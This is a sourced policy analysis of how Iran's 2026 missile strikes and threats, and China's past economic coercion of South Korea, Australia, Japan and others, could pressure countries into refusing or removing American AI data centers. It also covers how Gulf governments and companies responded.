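On June 17 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding, brokered by Pakistan, to end the war. The agreement broke down in July after Iran fired on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. On July 21 the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles (Altawell 2026, *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues) reports that satellite images later showed damage to two Amazon data centers there. Whether the missiles destroyed either site is unconfirmed.

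The Guards presented the attack as retaliation for the American bombing of a nuclear power plant under construction in Iran. A spokesman called the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy." Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) found no apparent effect on Amazon's services, because Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had been offline since April and its customers had moved elsewhere. The missiles may have destroyed equipment that Amazon hoped to repair, but they hardly reduced the compute in use.

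They are also weak evidence about wedging. Bahrain had attacked Iran in early July and hosts major American bases, so Iran had reasons to punish it that were unrelated to Amazon. The Guards said the same operation had targeted American air defenses and radars. They did not offer to spare Bahrain if it closed the data centers.

### The demand of October 18

Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf is the speaker of Iran's parliament and leads its delegation in the talks with Washington. On October 18 he wrote on X that "governments, funds, and firms in the region" should give no resources to any AI or data company "aiding invasions or killing children." He specified "No finance, equity, land and energy," and added that anyone who helped such companies would "face our enforcement." The English wording comes from AhlulBayt News Agency, an Iranian outlet.

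Unlike the earlier threats, this one was addressed to hosts and concerned things they control. The four items differ in how much a host would lose by withholding them. Finance, equity and land mostly go to new projects, so withholding them would amount to a refusal or a cap. A running data center needs electricity every hour, so cutting it off would amount to expulsion. Ghalibaf did not say whether he meant only new power connections or all of them.

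Ghalibaf's demand for no equity also covers investments far outside the Gulf. State-backed Gulf investors hold large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and in July the Abu Dhabi fund MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals, according to Fattah and colleagues. A fund that fully complied might have to stop financing data centers in Texas as well as in Abu Dhabi.

It is less clear which companies he meant, because he named none. The trade publication Capacity reported that the Revolutionary Guards had called the American military an "infanticide army" in their July statement, so he probably meant companies that serve the American or Israeli armed forces. A cloud provider with Pentagon contracts would presumably count, but it's uncertain whether Nvidia would count for supplying the chips, or an AI lab for a model that soldiers use through another company's cloud. The law and security journal Just Security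 noted that there were no public reports on whether the United States had used data centers in the Gulf during the war. A host that wanted to do only what the demand literally required would therefore have had little evidence about which companies it covered.

A government that wanted to give way quietly could use this vagueness. It could drop one contractor, say that none of the others met the description, and avoid an open break with Washington. But Iran could then decide that the host had not done enough. A host would have more reason to comply if Ghalibaf had named the companies and said what would satisfy Tehran.

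### What a host would gain by complying

Ghalibaf threatened only those who assist the companies, which implied an assurance that Iran would leave compliant hosts alone. Other Iranian statements made that assurance hard to believe. Less than a week earlier, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had warned of attacks on undersea cables, data centers and AI infrastructure if the United States and Israel resumed their offensive (Europa Press, 2026). He made no exception for hosts that had stopped financing AI companies.

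Iran also had many other targets. *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026), by ACLED, which records armed conflicts worldwide, counts 172 attacks on non-military infrastructure in the six Gulf monarchies between February 28 and July 30. Of these, 48 percent targeted energy facilities and 27 percent targeted airports and ports. Another 19 percent fell in a category that combines data centers with factories, financial centers and high-rise buildings. A host that removed every American server would still have had refineries, power stations and airports within range.

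The attacks were also spread unevenly over time, and the hosts would have learned from that pattern by October. ACLED divides the war into three phases: the initial fighting, the ceasefire and negotiations, and the renewed fighting after the June memorandum.

| Host | Feb. 28–Apr. 8 | Apr. 9–June 17 | June 18–July 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| Kuwait | 32 | 1 | 10 |
| Bahrain | 27 | 0 | 7 |
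| Saudi Arabia | 26 | 0 | 1 |
| Qatar | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Oman | 7 | 1 | 0 |

The UAE went from the most attacks of any host to none. ACLED attributes this to a more conciliatory policy toward Iran, under which the UAE restored flights and trade with Iran while keeping its relations with the United States and Israel. Kuwait and Bahrain remained hostile and attacked Iran themselves. The UAE had thus apparently obtained relief by conceding much less than Ghalibaf later asked for, and without closing or canceling a data center.

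The timing supports ACLED's explanation but doesn't prove it. Iran may have concentrated on Kuwait and Bahrain because of the American forces there, regardless of what the UAE did. The count also stops before a new round of fighting around the beginning of September. Still, an Emirati official reading Ghalibaf's post could point to months when ordinary diplomacy coincided with fewer attacks, and could find no case where expelling a data center had brought any benefit.

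### The Persian Gulf Data Authority

Ghalibaf opened his post by announcing that a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" was coming. Mehr News Agency, another Iranian outlet, called it the Persian Gulf Data Management Authority. Europa Press noted that he gave no details. There is no public evidence that, by early December, the authority had staff, rules or powers, or had acted against anyone.

The announcement could still be serious, because Iran has already created a body with a similar name. In May, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iranian authorities officially launched Persian Gulf Strait Authority*, it launched a Persian Gulf Strait Authority to provide information about conditions in the Strait of Hormuz, along with a state-run insurance platform for ships. A data authority might play a similar role for undersea internet cables. Zolfaghari said in May that Iran would charge fees for the cables.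 Ramazani's (2026) article for the Iranian state broadcaster HispanTV, *Soberanía de Irán sobre cables del estrecho de Ormuz remodelaría gobernanza global*, describes a plan that would also require permits, reserve repairs for Iran and put foreign technology companies under Iranian jurisdiction.

Such a scheme would give Tehran a way to pressure data center hosts without firing missiles, since a data center that loses its connections can't serve distant customers. The cables through the strait carry less than 1 percent of the world's international bandwidth, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography reported by Știrile ProTV, so Ramazani exaggerates when he credits them with about 99 percent of intercontinental internet traffic. They matter far more to the Gulf states, though several have other routes. Ghalibaf did not mention cables in his post, so its link to the authority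 is only a plausible guess.

### Rezaei's threat to CNN

Rezaei commanded the Revolutionary Guards from 1981 to 1997 and took over the Supreme National Security Council in August. At the end of November he told CNN that if Trump restarted the war, Iran would target data centers that American companies are building in the region. "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet," he said, according to the translation in TASS's *Iran to strike regional AI data centers if US resumes war*. He predicted an American economic crisis worse than the one in 1929. IBTimes UK's *Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century* adds that he named no particular sites and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack.

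Like the April video, this threat was aimed at the patron. Știrile ProTV reported that about half a dozen analysts whom CNN consulted expected such strikes to spare the American economy. Masha Kotkin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, expected strikes on unfinished data centers to hurt the Gulf economies more than the American one. Gulf News' *Tehran raises stakes with data centre threat* noted that the supreme leader, not Rezaei, has final authority over the Iranian military.

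If Kotkin is right, the hosts would suffer most of the harm from a decision made in Washington. That prospect gives them a strong reason to argue against another war, and disagreement about the war could itself weaken the alliance. But it gives them much less reason to refuse American compute. The October demand supposedly let a host protect itself by its own conduct, while under Rezaei's threat its safety depended on what Trump did. A government gains little by complying if it expects Iran to strike its territory anyway.

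Iranian officials may not have meant the statements to fit together. Ghalibaf spoke as a politician and negotiator and Rezaei as a security official, and each may have been trying to strengthen Iran's position in stalled talks. But the hosts had to judge the statements together, and the later one made the earlier one less persuasive.

### How the Gulf governments responded

No Gulf government is known to have refused, capped or expelled American compute in response to Iran. The UAE rejected the idea most openly. In early May its ambassador to Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, told a conference on AI, "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down on it." He was speaking to an American audience about American technology, so he had good reason to sound firm. The construction work is better evidence of the UAE's commitment. Greg Jasmin, the Khazna executive who described the campus's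 progress to Khaleej Times, said the company had bought equipment and moved it to the site before the war disrupted deliveries. Khazna had roughly 300 megawatts in operation and almost 370 more under construction or in testing across the UAE.

The October demand did not stop new agreements either. On November 2, the state oil company ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced a multiyear partnership in the presence of Abu Dhabi's crown prince, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). ADNOC will use OpenAI's software to plan drilling and trading. The companies had probably been negotiating since before Ghalibaf's post, and ADNOC is buying software rather than supplying land or power. Still, Abu Dhabi could have postponed the ceremony if it had wanted to avoid provoking Tehran.

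Saudi Arabia also went ahead. In early September the state-backed company Humain was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors for data centers and said its program was on schedule. ACLED's table of targets lists no Saudi targets in the category that includes data centers, so Saudi Arabia's resolve was tested less severely than the UAE's.

The evidence from the four smaller states is thinner. The American investor Brookfield confirmed by May that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund would go ahead. In Bahrain, Amazon says it is working with the authorities and remains committed to its customers. Kuwait and Oman have received little attention as AI hosts, since most of the roughly 115 data centers in the six countries are in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. A ministry in any of the four could have shelved an application without anyone reporting it, though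 an open expulsion would have been much more likely to be reported.

The hosts kept the data centers, but several became more cautious about the conflict. ACLED describes growing frustration among Gulf governments with American security guarantees, which pushed them toward diplomacy with Tehran. It cites reports that the United States let some Iranian projectiles pass when they did not threaten American forces. ACLED expects Saudi Arabia to follow the UAE in avoiding escalation, and Qatar and Oman were already mediating.

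This differs somewhat from what Crawford's theory predicts. Fear of Iran did not simply drive the hosts toward the United States, because they had begun to doubt its protection. Yet they kept the American data centers, which they were counting on for income after oil. They made their concessions to Iran on flights, trade and diplomacy instead, where these were small and easy to reverse.

### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

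Iran's attacks on its neighbors apparently changed where the UAE will put its compute. Reuters reported on September 11, citing six people familiar with the matter, that Emirati officials were revising plans for the 5-gigawatt campus. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centers in different parts of the country, according to the version of the story in The Straits Times. The officials had begun their review soon after the attacks started. Their plans included interceptors against drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, and some underground buildings.

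The first phase will stay where it is, with extra protection. Reuters could not establish how close the officials were to a final plan or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42 neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying that the work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

Integrated Security Systems told Bloomberg that the walls and server shielding it sells add about 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center. On the $30 billion first phase, that would be $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, or roughly a third as much if the estimate covers only the buildings and not the chips. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, quotes the owner of an American bunker company, who says building underground costs twice as much per square foot as building above ground and expects it to take more than three years,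 compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary site. Both estimates come from people who sell this kind of protection, and neither is for the UAE.

Chips account for most of the cost of an AI data center, so even doubling the building costs would add no more than about a third to the total. The delay may matter more, because a late site earns nothing while the rest of the industry moves to newer chips.

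### How well the defenses worked

The case for staying in the Gulf depends partly on air defense. By May 6, according to Soliman, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, of which 150 missiles (about 7 percent) and 253 drones (about 5 percent) hit something. Soliman concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible at present."

ACLED's data look much worse, with more than 70 percent of the attacks it counted on non-military infrastructure causing damage or a fire at the intended target. Soliman's figures are for individual missiles and drones, while one attack in ACLED's data can involve many of them and counts as damaging if a single one gets through. Reporters are also more likely to notice an attack that hits something. ACLED, whose figures run to the end of July, warns that interceptor stocks were shrinking.

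The risk to a data center is better measured per attack than per drone. If each drone has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, at least one of 20 will do so about 64 percent of the time. A refinery can keep running after losing a storage tank, but in March a fire and the water used to put it out disabled an Amazon site. Defenses that stop 95 percent of drones can protect a country's economy as a whole without protecting every building, which is a good reason to spread the compute over several sites.

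### Companies and investors

Gulf governments own much of the AI program and regard it as part of their countries' future. American companies can more easily build their next data center elsewhere, and they have been less outspoken. Jasmin said customers asked after the strikes whether Khazna was still building. "Everybody was concerned," he told Khaleej Times. Khazna later said it had seen no slowdown in demand, though a developer would be unlikely to announce one.

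Amazon, which suffered the most, is staying in both the UAE and Bahrain. It is replacing damaged equipment in the UAE and says it is committed to Bahrain for the long term, but has given no date for reopening there. It also plans to make up to 50 megawatts of capacity available in Saudi Arabia by 2028 as part of a larger collaboration. Microsoft confirmed that its new Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November 2026.

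OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. The company says it is making good progress in the UAE, but it has pulled back from several Stargate projects in other countries. Fattah and colleagues report that the Abu Dhabi campus has stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. OpenAI also dropped the name from newer projects elsewhere, so the change probably has little to do with Iran.

Investors have split in a similar way. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data center operators in the region, told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred. Some international investors were continuing almost as before, he said, while others preferred to wait. Winston Ma of New York University expected the large cloud companies to spread their risk over more countries. He warned that the Gulf could end up with "high-tech real estate with empty servers" if those companies did not make long-term commitments.

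If American tenants sign up for less capacity, the later phases of the Abu Dhabi campus will shrink even though the Emirati government still wants them. So far there is more evidence of hesitation than of withdrawal. Washington also made it easier this year for G42 to buy advanced chips, which favors expansion.

### Did the campaign work?

Soliman argued in May that the strikes were meant to make investors hesitate and had failed, because the Gulf still had the money, cheap energy and location that had attracted AI companies. In *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026), written after the Reuters report, the English-language Iranian newspaper *Tehran Times* presented the redesign as proof that Iran had succeeded.

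Tehran Times presented options as decisions, although its source, Reuters, reported that officials were still considering them. It also called the plan dismantled, although the first phase was going ahead and Reuters's sources expected the rest to move to other sites in the UAE. Its point about cost is sounder, since The National, an Emirati newspaper with no sympathy for Iran's campaign, also predicts that the UAE will have to deliver power to more places, at higher cost and under military protection.

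Soliman had himself recommended several sites, spare power and cooling, and stronger air defenses, so the redesign does not refute him. But his claim that the attacks failed is too broad. If Iran wanted to make investors nervous, it partly succeeded with the foreign ones, and Soliman acknowledges that some American companies were waiting to see what would happen. His confidence about the Gulf governments has held up better, at least in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

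Iran has not visibly obtained what Ghalibaf demanded. No host has announced even the mildest step, refusing a new project, and dispersing the campus would keep the planned compute in the UAE. The only compute the hosts have lost is Amazon cloud capacity in Bahrain and the UAE, which Iran removed by force.

On December 5 the October demand was less than seven weeks old, too recent to judge its effect by new construction. A government that had decided to comply would most likely delay a later phase and blame the cost of the redesign. The first sign would be a total below 5 gigawatts in the new Emirati plan, though the tenants might have chosen that reduction themselves.

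## China's economic pressure on hosts of American systems

China trades with nearly every country that hosts American data centers, so it can pressure them without threatening force. But as of December 5, 2026, there is no publicly known case of Beijing telling a government to refuse, limit or remove an American data center. Chinese officials may have made such a demand in private, and a government that gave in would have had no reason to announce it.

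The public evidence comes from China's opposition to other American systems and policies abroad, such as missile defenses in South Korea, missile launchers in the Philippines and Japan, and technology agreements in Southeast Asia. A missile battery resembles a data center in that the host supplies the land and Americans supply the equipment. But a host may need the battery for its own defense, and China may fear it far more than it fears a data center.

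### THAAD in South Korea, 2013–2017

THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) is an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles. In June 2014 the commander of American forces in South Korea proposed stationing it there because of North Korea's nuclear and missile programs. China saw having the system so close to its borders as a threat to its security.

Beijing was courting Seoul at the time. After Park Geun-hye became president in 2013, China gave her government a diplomatic channel that Beijing had previously reserved for Washington and Moscow, and the two presidents held six summits in three years. In July 2014, Xi Jinping became the first Chinese head of state to visit South Korea before North Korea. For a year and a half, Park's government insisted that Washington had made no request about THAAD and that Seoul had made no decision. Wallsh and colleagues think China's measures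 helped produce this hesitation, or at least reinforced it.

The courtship failed over North Korea. When Pyongyang tested a nuclear device in January 2016, Park asked Beijing to support a firm international response, the help she most wanted from it, and Beijing declined. Seoul opened formal talks with Washington about THAAD in February and agreed to the deployment in July.

China then suspended high-level defense talks and pressured South Korean businesses. Regulators banned South Korean pop music and television dramas, and the tourism authority discouraged travel to South Korea. State-controlled newspapers encouraged a boycott of Korean cars and cosmetics. The government stopped subsidizing electric cars that used South Korean batteries, and exporters faced irregular delays at Chinese customs.

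The conglomerate Lotte, which had leased the land for the battery to the South Korean government, suffered most. By April 2017 China had forced about 90 percent of Lotte's supermarkets in China to close, often by citing fire safety violations. Lotte eventually sold all its Chinese stores. The Hyundai Research Institute, a South Korean think tank, estimated that the dispute would cost South Korea 8.5 trillion won (about $7.5 billion) in 2017, or 0.5 percent of its economic output, and China only 1.1 trillion won. The number of Chinese visitors to South Korea fell by almost half that year.

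The first part of the battery still went into operation in the spring of 2017. In May, South Koreans elected Moon Jae-in, who had promised to review the deployment. Moon was surprised to learn that the two militaries were bringing in four more launchers, and he halted their deployment for an environmental assessment that could have taken more than a year. In late July, North Korea tested an intercontinental missile, and within hours Moon decided to deploy the launchers.

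The dispute ended in October. Foreign Minister Kang Kyung-wha told the National Assembly that Seoul was not considering more THAAD deployments, would not join a regional American missile defense system, and would not enter a three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. The next day, the two foreign ministries announced that relations would return to normal. Kang's statements became known as the Three No's.

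Wallsh and colleagues call the episode a failure to prevent deployment, because China had openly tried to stop THAAD and the full battery is in South Korea. They still code the outcome as mixed, because both presidents hesitated and the Three No's limited future cooperation with Washington. They add that Seoul might not have deployed the full battery if North Korea had been less threatening. China also lost goodwill, as the share of South Koreans who saw it as a reliable partner fell from 33 percent in 2016 to 14 percent in 2019.

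The value of the Three No's is unclear, because Seoul may have promised only to avoid things it had no plans to do. But the promise let China end an economic pressure campaign that had failed to achieve its main aim, and it let South Korea keep the THAAD battery.

South Korea's pledge not to add more THAAD launchers is effectively a cap. A similar promise about AI compute would require many hosts to give up more. South Korea gave up only batteries that might never have been deployed, while a Gulf state would give up most of its planned capacity. China would gain more from such a promise than it did from South Korea's, but the host would have more reason to refuse.

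Moon's environmental assessment may be easier to copy. It stopped the extra launchers for two months without any public concession to Beijing, and a government can delay a data center in the same way. That delay would probably last longer, because a host that puts off a data center loses income and may lose the project to a neighbor, but does not become less safe. When Seoul hesitated over THAAD, North Korea tested the kind of weapon that made missile defense look necessary.

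China's promise to leave a compliant host alone is also easier to believe than Iran's. Beijing ended its campaign once Seoul made the three statements, though too late to help Lotte.

### Australia after 2020

Australia also looked vulnerable. China had been its largest trading partner since 2007, and trade with China had helped it avoid a recession during the global financial crisis. In April 2020 the Australian government called for an international inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Over the following months, China restricted imports of Australian barley, beef, wine, coal and other goods.

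That November the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, including Australia's exclusion of the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from its 5G mobile network. The dispute therefore involved digital infrastructure, but China was asking Australia to admit Chinese suppliers, not to expel American ones.

Australia moved closer to the United States. It became more active in the Quad, a grouping with the United States, Japan and India, and in 2021 it formed the AUKUS partnership with the United States and Britain, which is meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Wallsh and colleagues count this as blowback. Trade pressure was not the only cause, since earlier Chinese efforts to influence Australian politics had already made the Australian government suspicious.

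South Korea could end China's pressure more easily than Australia could. South Korea hosted one American system, and a three-sentence statement from a minister was enough to end the pressure. China complained about Australia's foreign investment rules, research institutes and press as well as its telecommunications, and Australia could not have satisfied it without changing much of its foreign policy. The contrast fits Crawford's advice to keep demands modest. A Chinese demand about a single data center would look more like the South Korean case, unless China added it to a longer list.

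### Typhon launchers in the Philippines and Japan

The Typhon is an American ground launcher for Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can fly about 1,600 kilometers, and for SM-6 missiles. The US Army brought it to the northern Philippines for an exercise in April 2024 and left it there. China repeatedly demanded its removal. In January 2025 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. offered to send it back if China stopped claiming Philippine territory and harassing Filipino fishermen. China did not accept. Marcos's conditions were so demanding that he was probably making a point about Chinese behavior.

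American forces first brought the Typhon missile launcher to Japan in September 2025, and China objected (Chavez, 2025, *China bristles at US Army’s Typhon missile launcher in Japan*). The Russian portal Mail.ru reported that Beijing called on Washington and Tokyo to drop the plan before the launchers returned in 2026. They arrived in June anyway, this time at Kanoya, a Japanese military base. China then sent a diplomatic note, according to *Japan’s deployment of Typhon missile system another example of Japan’s accelerated remilitarization* (Global Times, 2026).

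Japanese officials called the deployment of Typhon launchers at Kanoya temporary. But The Insider's *Russia demands removal of U.S. Typhon missile systems from Japan* (2026) reports that the launchers were due to be stored at an American base elsewhere in Japan from about mid-October. Tokyo could truthfully say that they had left Kanoya, while the United States kept them in the country. A host could similarly close one controversial AI compute site while the operator expanded another.

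China is not publicly known to have imposed a penalty specifically for either Typhon deployment. By 2026 it was already punishing Japan over Taiwan, so it had fewer new threats to make. Japan also had no assurance that removing the launchers would restore the trade it had lost over Taiwan.

### Minerals and the dispute with Japan

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which might lead to a Japanese military response. Beijing demanded that she retract the remark. It cut flights to Japan, warned Chinese citizens against traveling there and suspended imports of Japanese seafood. In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military applications) to Japan for military purposes (Liu, 2026, *China bans certain rare earths and other exports to Japan*).

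In February China cut off 20 named Japanese organizations from dual-use goods, including parts of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. According to HotNews.ro's *China anunță restricții la export care să oprească „remilitarizarea” Japoniei*, China also prohibited foreigners from passing Chinese dual-use goods on to them. Beijing could apply the same method to a company that builds or runs data centers for Americans. The host government would then face pressure from one important company instead of from its whole export industry.

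As of June, China had sent Japan no dysprosium or terbium, two metals used in strong magnets, since October 2025. It had also sent none of some intermediate forms of tungsten since January, but exports of light rare earths were almost normal. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) suggests that China wanted to hurt Japan without provoking the United States. Beijing might be just as cautious with an AI host, because an attack on an American company's supplies would be harder for Washington to ignore.

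Takaichi won a landslide election in February and still had not retracted her remark in June. In October the Financial Times reported that Tokyo had asked Washington to help persuade China to ease the restrictions, because Japan might run short of yttrium. Beijing defended the controls as lawful in its reply, reported in Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). The request fits Izumikawa's argument that pressure on the weaker partner can become a burden on the stronger one. It is not yet clear whether the request has caused friction between Tokyo and Washington.

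China has suspended its broadest mineral controls. The rules, announced in October 2025, would require foreign companies to get China's permission to ship certain goods made with Chinese inputs from one foreign country to another, according to O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025). Beijing suspended them a month later as part of a truce with Washington, and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs to January 10, 2027. If the rules took effect, China could restrict a host's supplies from third countries as well as from China itself.

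A separate ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is on hold until January 27. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the ordinary licensing requirements and a ban on exports to American military users still apply. Beijing could try to extend the military-user ban to an American cloud company that works for the Pentagon, much as Ghalibaf singled out companies that assist in war.

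### Complaints about chips, trade deals and Pax Silica

China has also complained about American agreements that directly affect AI hosts. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade deal with the United States that commits it to aligning with American export controls on sensitive technology. A month later, Chinese officials expressed "grave concerns" to their Malaysian counterparts. They had already complained to Cambodia about a similar deal. Free Malaysia Today's *China demands Malaysia, Cambodia clarify trade deals with US* (2025) notes that Beijing had often warned countries in general terms but had apparently never before complained to one directly.

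The complaint mattered to AI because Malaysia was agreeing to help keep American chips out of Chinese hands. China asked only that Malaysia handle the matter properly in light of its long-term interests. It did not object to the data centers themselves and announced no penalty, so this was at most very mild coercion.

On November 16, 2026, Washington tightened its rules on advanced chips, requiring licenses to ship them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and to supply foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that shipments to American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. China's foreign ministry promised "necessary steps" to protect Chinese interests, but it addressed Washington rather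 than the host countries.

Malaysia soon sided with the United States on a related matter, announcing on November 24 that it would advise data center operators not to serve seven companies on an American blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. Malaysia has more than half of the data center capacity under construction in Southeast Asia, and most of that investment would be worth little without American chips, so a polite Chinese complaint was unlikely to outweigh its interest in keeping access to them.

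China may have refrained from opposing the data centers because its own companies use some of them. The New York Times reported that one of the blacklisted firms had run Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a building in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. YTL, which owns the building, denied that its data centers had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers. If Chinese companies do rent such capacity, closing the sites would hurt them too. The November rule weakens this reason for restraint, because Beijing will have less to lose if a host rejects the next project once Chinese tenants can no longer use the chips.

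The broadest American project of this kind is Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. Seven countries founded it in December 2025, and it had 26 signatories by November 2026, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. The UAE and Qatar were members by April 2026 (Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts, *Pax Silica*, 2026), so Iran's campaign had neither kept these two Gulf hosts out of the coalition nor made them leave.

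China's public response has been cautious. When Reuters reported in August that Washington planned to make countries choose between the American coalition and a Chinese one, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that every country had the right to choose its partners, according to The Straits Times' *China urges respect for digital sovereignty in AI race*. This position suits a country that wants access to everyone's market. It would also make it embarrassing for China to openly demand that hosts expel American companies.

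Beijing spoke much more sharply about a proposed ammunition plant in the Philippines that a US-led defense group was considering funding. A spokesman warned that a country willing to become a "powder keg" would suffer for it, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *China cautions US allies over proposed Philippine arms facility*. The difference suggests that China objects more strongly to American weapons than to American computing. A data center with openly military customers might therefore draw a stronger reaction than an ordinary one.

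The closest case to a refusal also comes from the Philippines, where the government wants to build a 1,620-hectare Pax Silica industrial hub north of Manila. On November 20 Marcos said that the site would have no data centers. He said this in Shenzhen, China, where he was attending a summit, but he was answering questions about environmental protests at home. Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026) reports that he reaffirmed his support for the coalition and said no one had signed an agreement. *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub* (Seth, 2026) describes the hub as part of an attempt to build AI supply chains without China. If Beijing had been behind Marcos's statement, it would have kept data centers off the site without ending his support for the coalition.

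### What data centers need from China

An AI data center depends on American-designed chips, but much of its other equipment can come from China, including the optical transceivers that convert electrical signals into light so that servers can exchange data over fiber. According to a China Daily report in Kayhan's *China Opposes U.S. Abuse of National Security to Target Chinese Firms*, American regulators are drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models, partly because they fear that China could disrupt American data centers. A ban would push American operators toward other suppliers, but hosts that kept buying Chinese transceivers would remain exposed to such disruption.

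Data centers also need batteries to keep the servers running when the power fails. The International Energy Agency estimates that China makes more than three quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. South Korean and Japanese companies make them too, but much of the graphite they need comes from China. The export controls that Beijing suspended in November 2025 covered lithium batteries and the synthetic graphite used in them, according to *Çin İhracat Kontrol Önlemlerini Askıya Aldı* (2025), a Turkish version of a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

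Transformers, which lower the grid's high voltage to a level a building can use, would probably take the longest to replace. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that American buyers waited about two and a half years for a large one. A host that lost a Chinese supplier would have to join the queue at another manufacturer.

Chipmakers use gallium and germanium, but the UAE and Malaysia import servers with the chips already inside, so a mineral embargo against Abu Dhabi would barely affect its AI campus. An embargo against Japan could do more, because the chip industry needs yttrium for its equipment, but the shortage would affect chip buyers worldwide. Beijing would be pressuring many hosts at once, most of which had done nothing to provoke it.

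How quickly a country can replace Chinese supplies depends on the material. Japan began looking for other sources of rare earths after China restricted shipments in 2010, yet it still gets about 60 percent of its imports from China, according to Asia Financial's *Japan Says China's Dual-Use Export Ban is 'Unacceptable'*. Chinese tungsten has been easier to replace, and Mitsubishi Materials now gets about 70 percent of its supply from recycled metal. But this still took years, as Japanese companies began improving their recycling after 2010.

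A running data center already has its transformers, batteries and cables, so cutting off Chinese equipment would mostly delay new sites. This would be closer to a cap on American compute than an expulsion. The cutoff would be a wedge only if China offered to resume deliveries in return for a political concession.

### Pressure on the rest of the economy

China retaliated against South Korea for hosting an American missile battery by targeting shops, tourism and television rather than the battery's supplies. It would have similar reasons to target other parts of the economy when pressing a country that hosts American AI compute. If China withheld transformers from a data center, the American operator would bear much of the cost, whereas a ban on the host's food exports would hurt local farmers, who can complain to their government. A data center also employs few people once it is running,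 so it has few local defenders.

Nomura economist Takahide Kiuchi estimated that three months of Chinese restrictions on rare earths would cost Japanese businesses 660 billion yen, or about $4.2 billion. That is more than seven times the roughly $550 million that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt data center. A year of restrictions would reduce Japan's economic output by 0.43 percent, close to the estimated effect of the THAAD dispute on South Korea.

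Broad pressure can backfire politically, however, because many people notice it and may blame China instead of the project. The collapse of South Korean trust in China and the backlash in Australia both followed measures that hit ordinary businesses. Lotte's experience suggests a narrower approach, in which Beijing punishes the local company that provides the land or the power. That company may have far more at stake in China than in its contract with the American operator, and it could withdraw without its government having to give in.

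Chinese economic pressure would work only on companies that do a lot of business in China. China would have difficulty pressuring G42 this way, which depends on Washington for its chips. Malaysian and South Korean conglomerates are probably more exposed, and the American tenant may be too if it makes or sells products in China.

### How hosts and their partners can respond

A host that loses Chinese buyers can sell its goods elsewhere, most easily if they are standard goods with a world market. When China stopped buying Australian coal in 2020, exporters found other customers, including in India, Japan and South Korea. Barley growers also found new markets, but winemakers and lobster fishermen, who had depended more heavily on Chinese buyers, lost much more. Selling elsewhere offers little help to a hotel that relied on Chinese tourists or a carmaker that cannot find dysprosium.

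The European Union has a defense, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which took effect in December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to interfere in a policy choice by the EU or a member state. It would probably apply if China used such measures to punish Ireland for approving an American data center. The European Commission investigates first, and a qualified majority of member governments then decides whether the conduct is coercion. If talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, restrictions on investment or exclusion from public contracts.

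The investigation can take about four months, and the governments' decision about two more. China closed most of Lotte's stores in less time than that. The instrument also does not protect Norway or Britain, where Nscale builds data centers, or any host in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. It is probably most useful as a deterrent, because China would have to weigh a quarrel with one small country against its trade with the whole EU.

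In 2023 the political scientist Victor Cha proposed a wider arrangement, which he calls collective resilience. Countries that China has coerced or might coerce would promise to retaliate together by withholding goods that China buys mainly from them. Each country may be too weak to deter Beijing alone, but together they supply many goods that China could not easily replace. Cha wants the threat to be convincing enough that no one has to carry it out.

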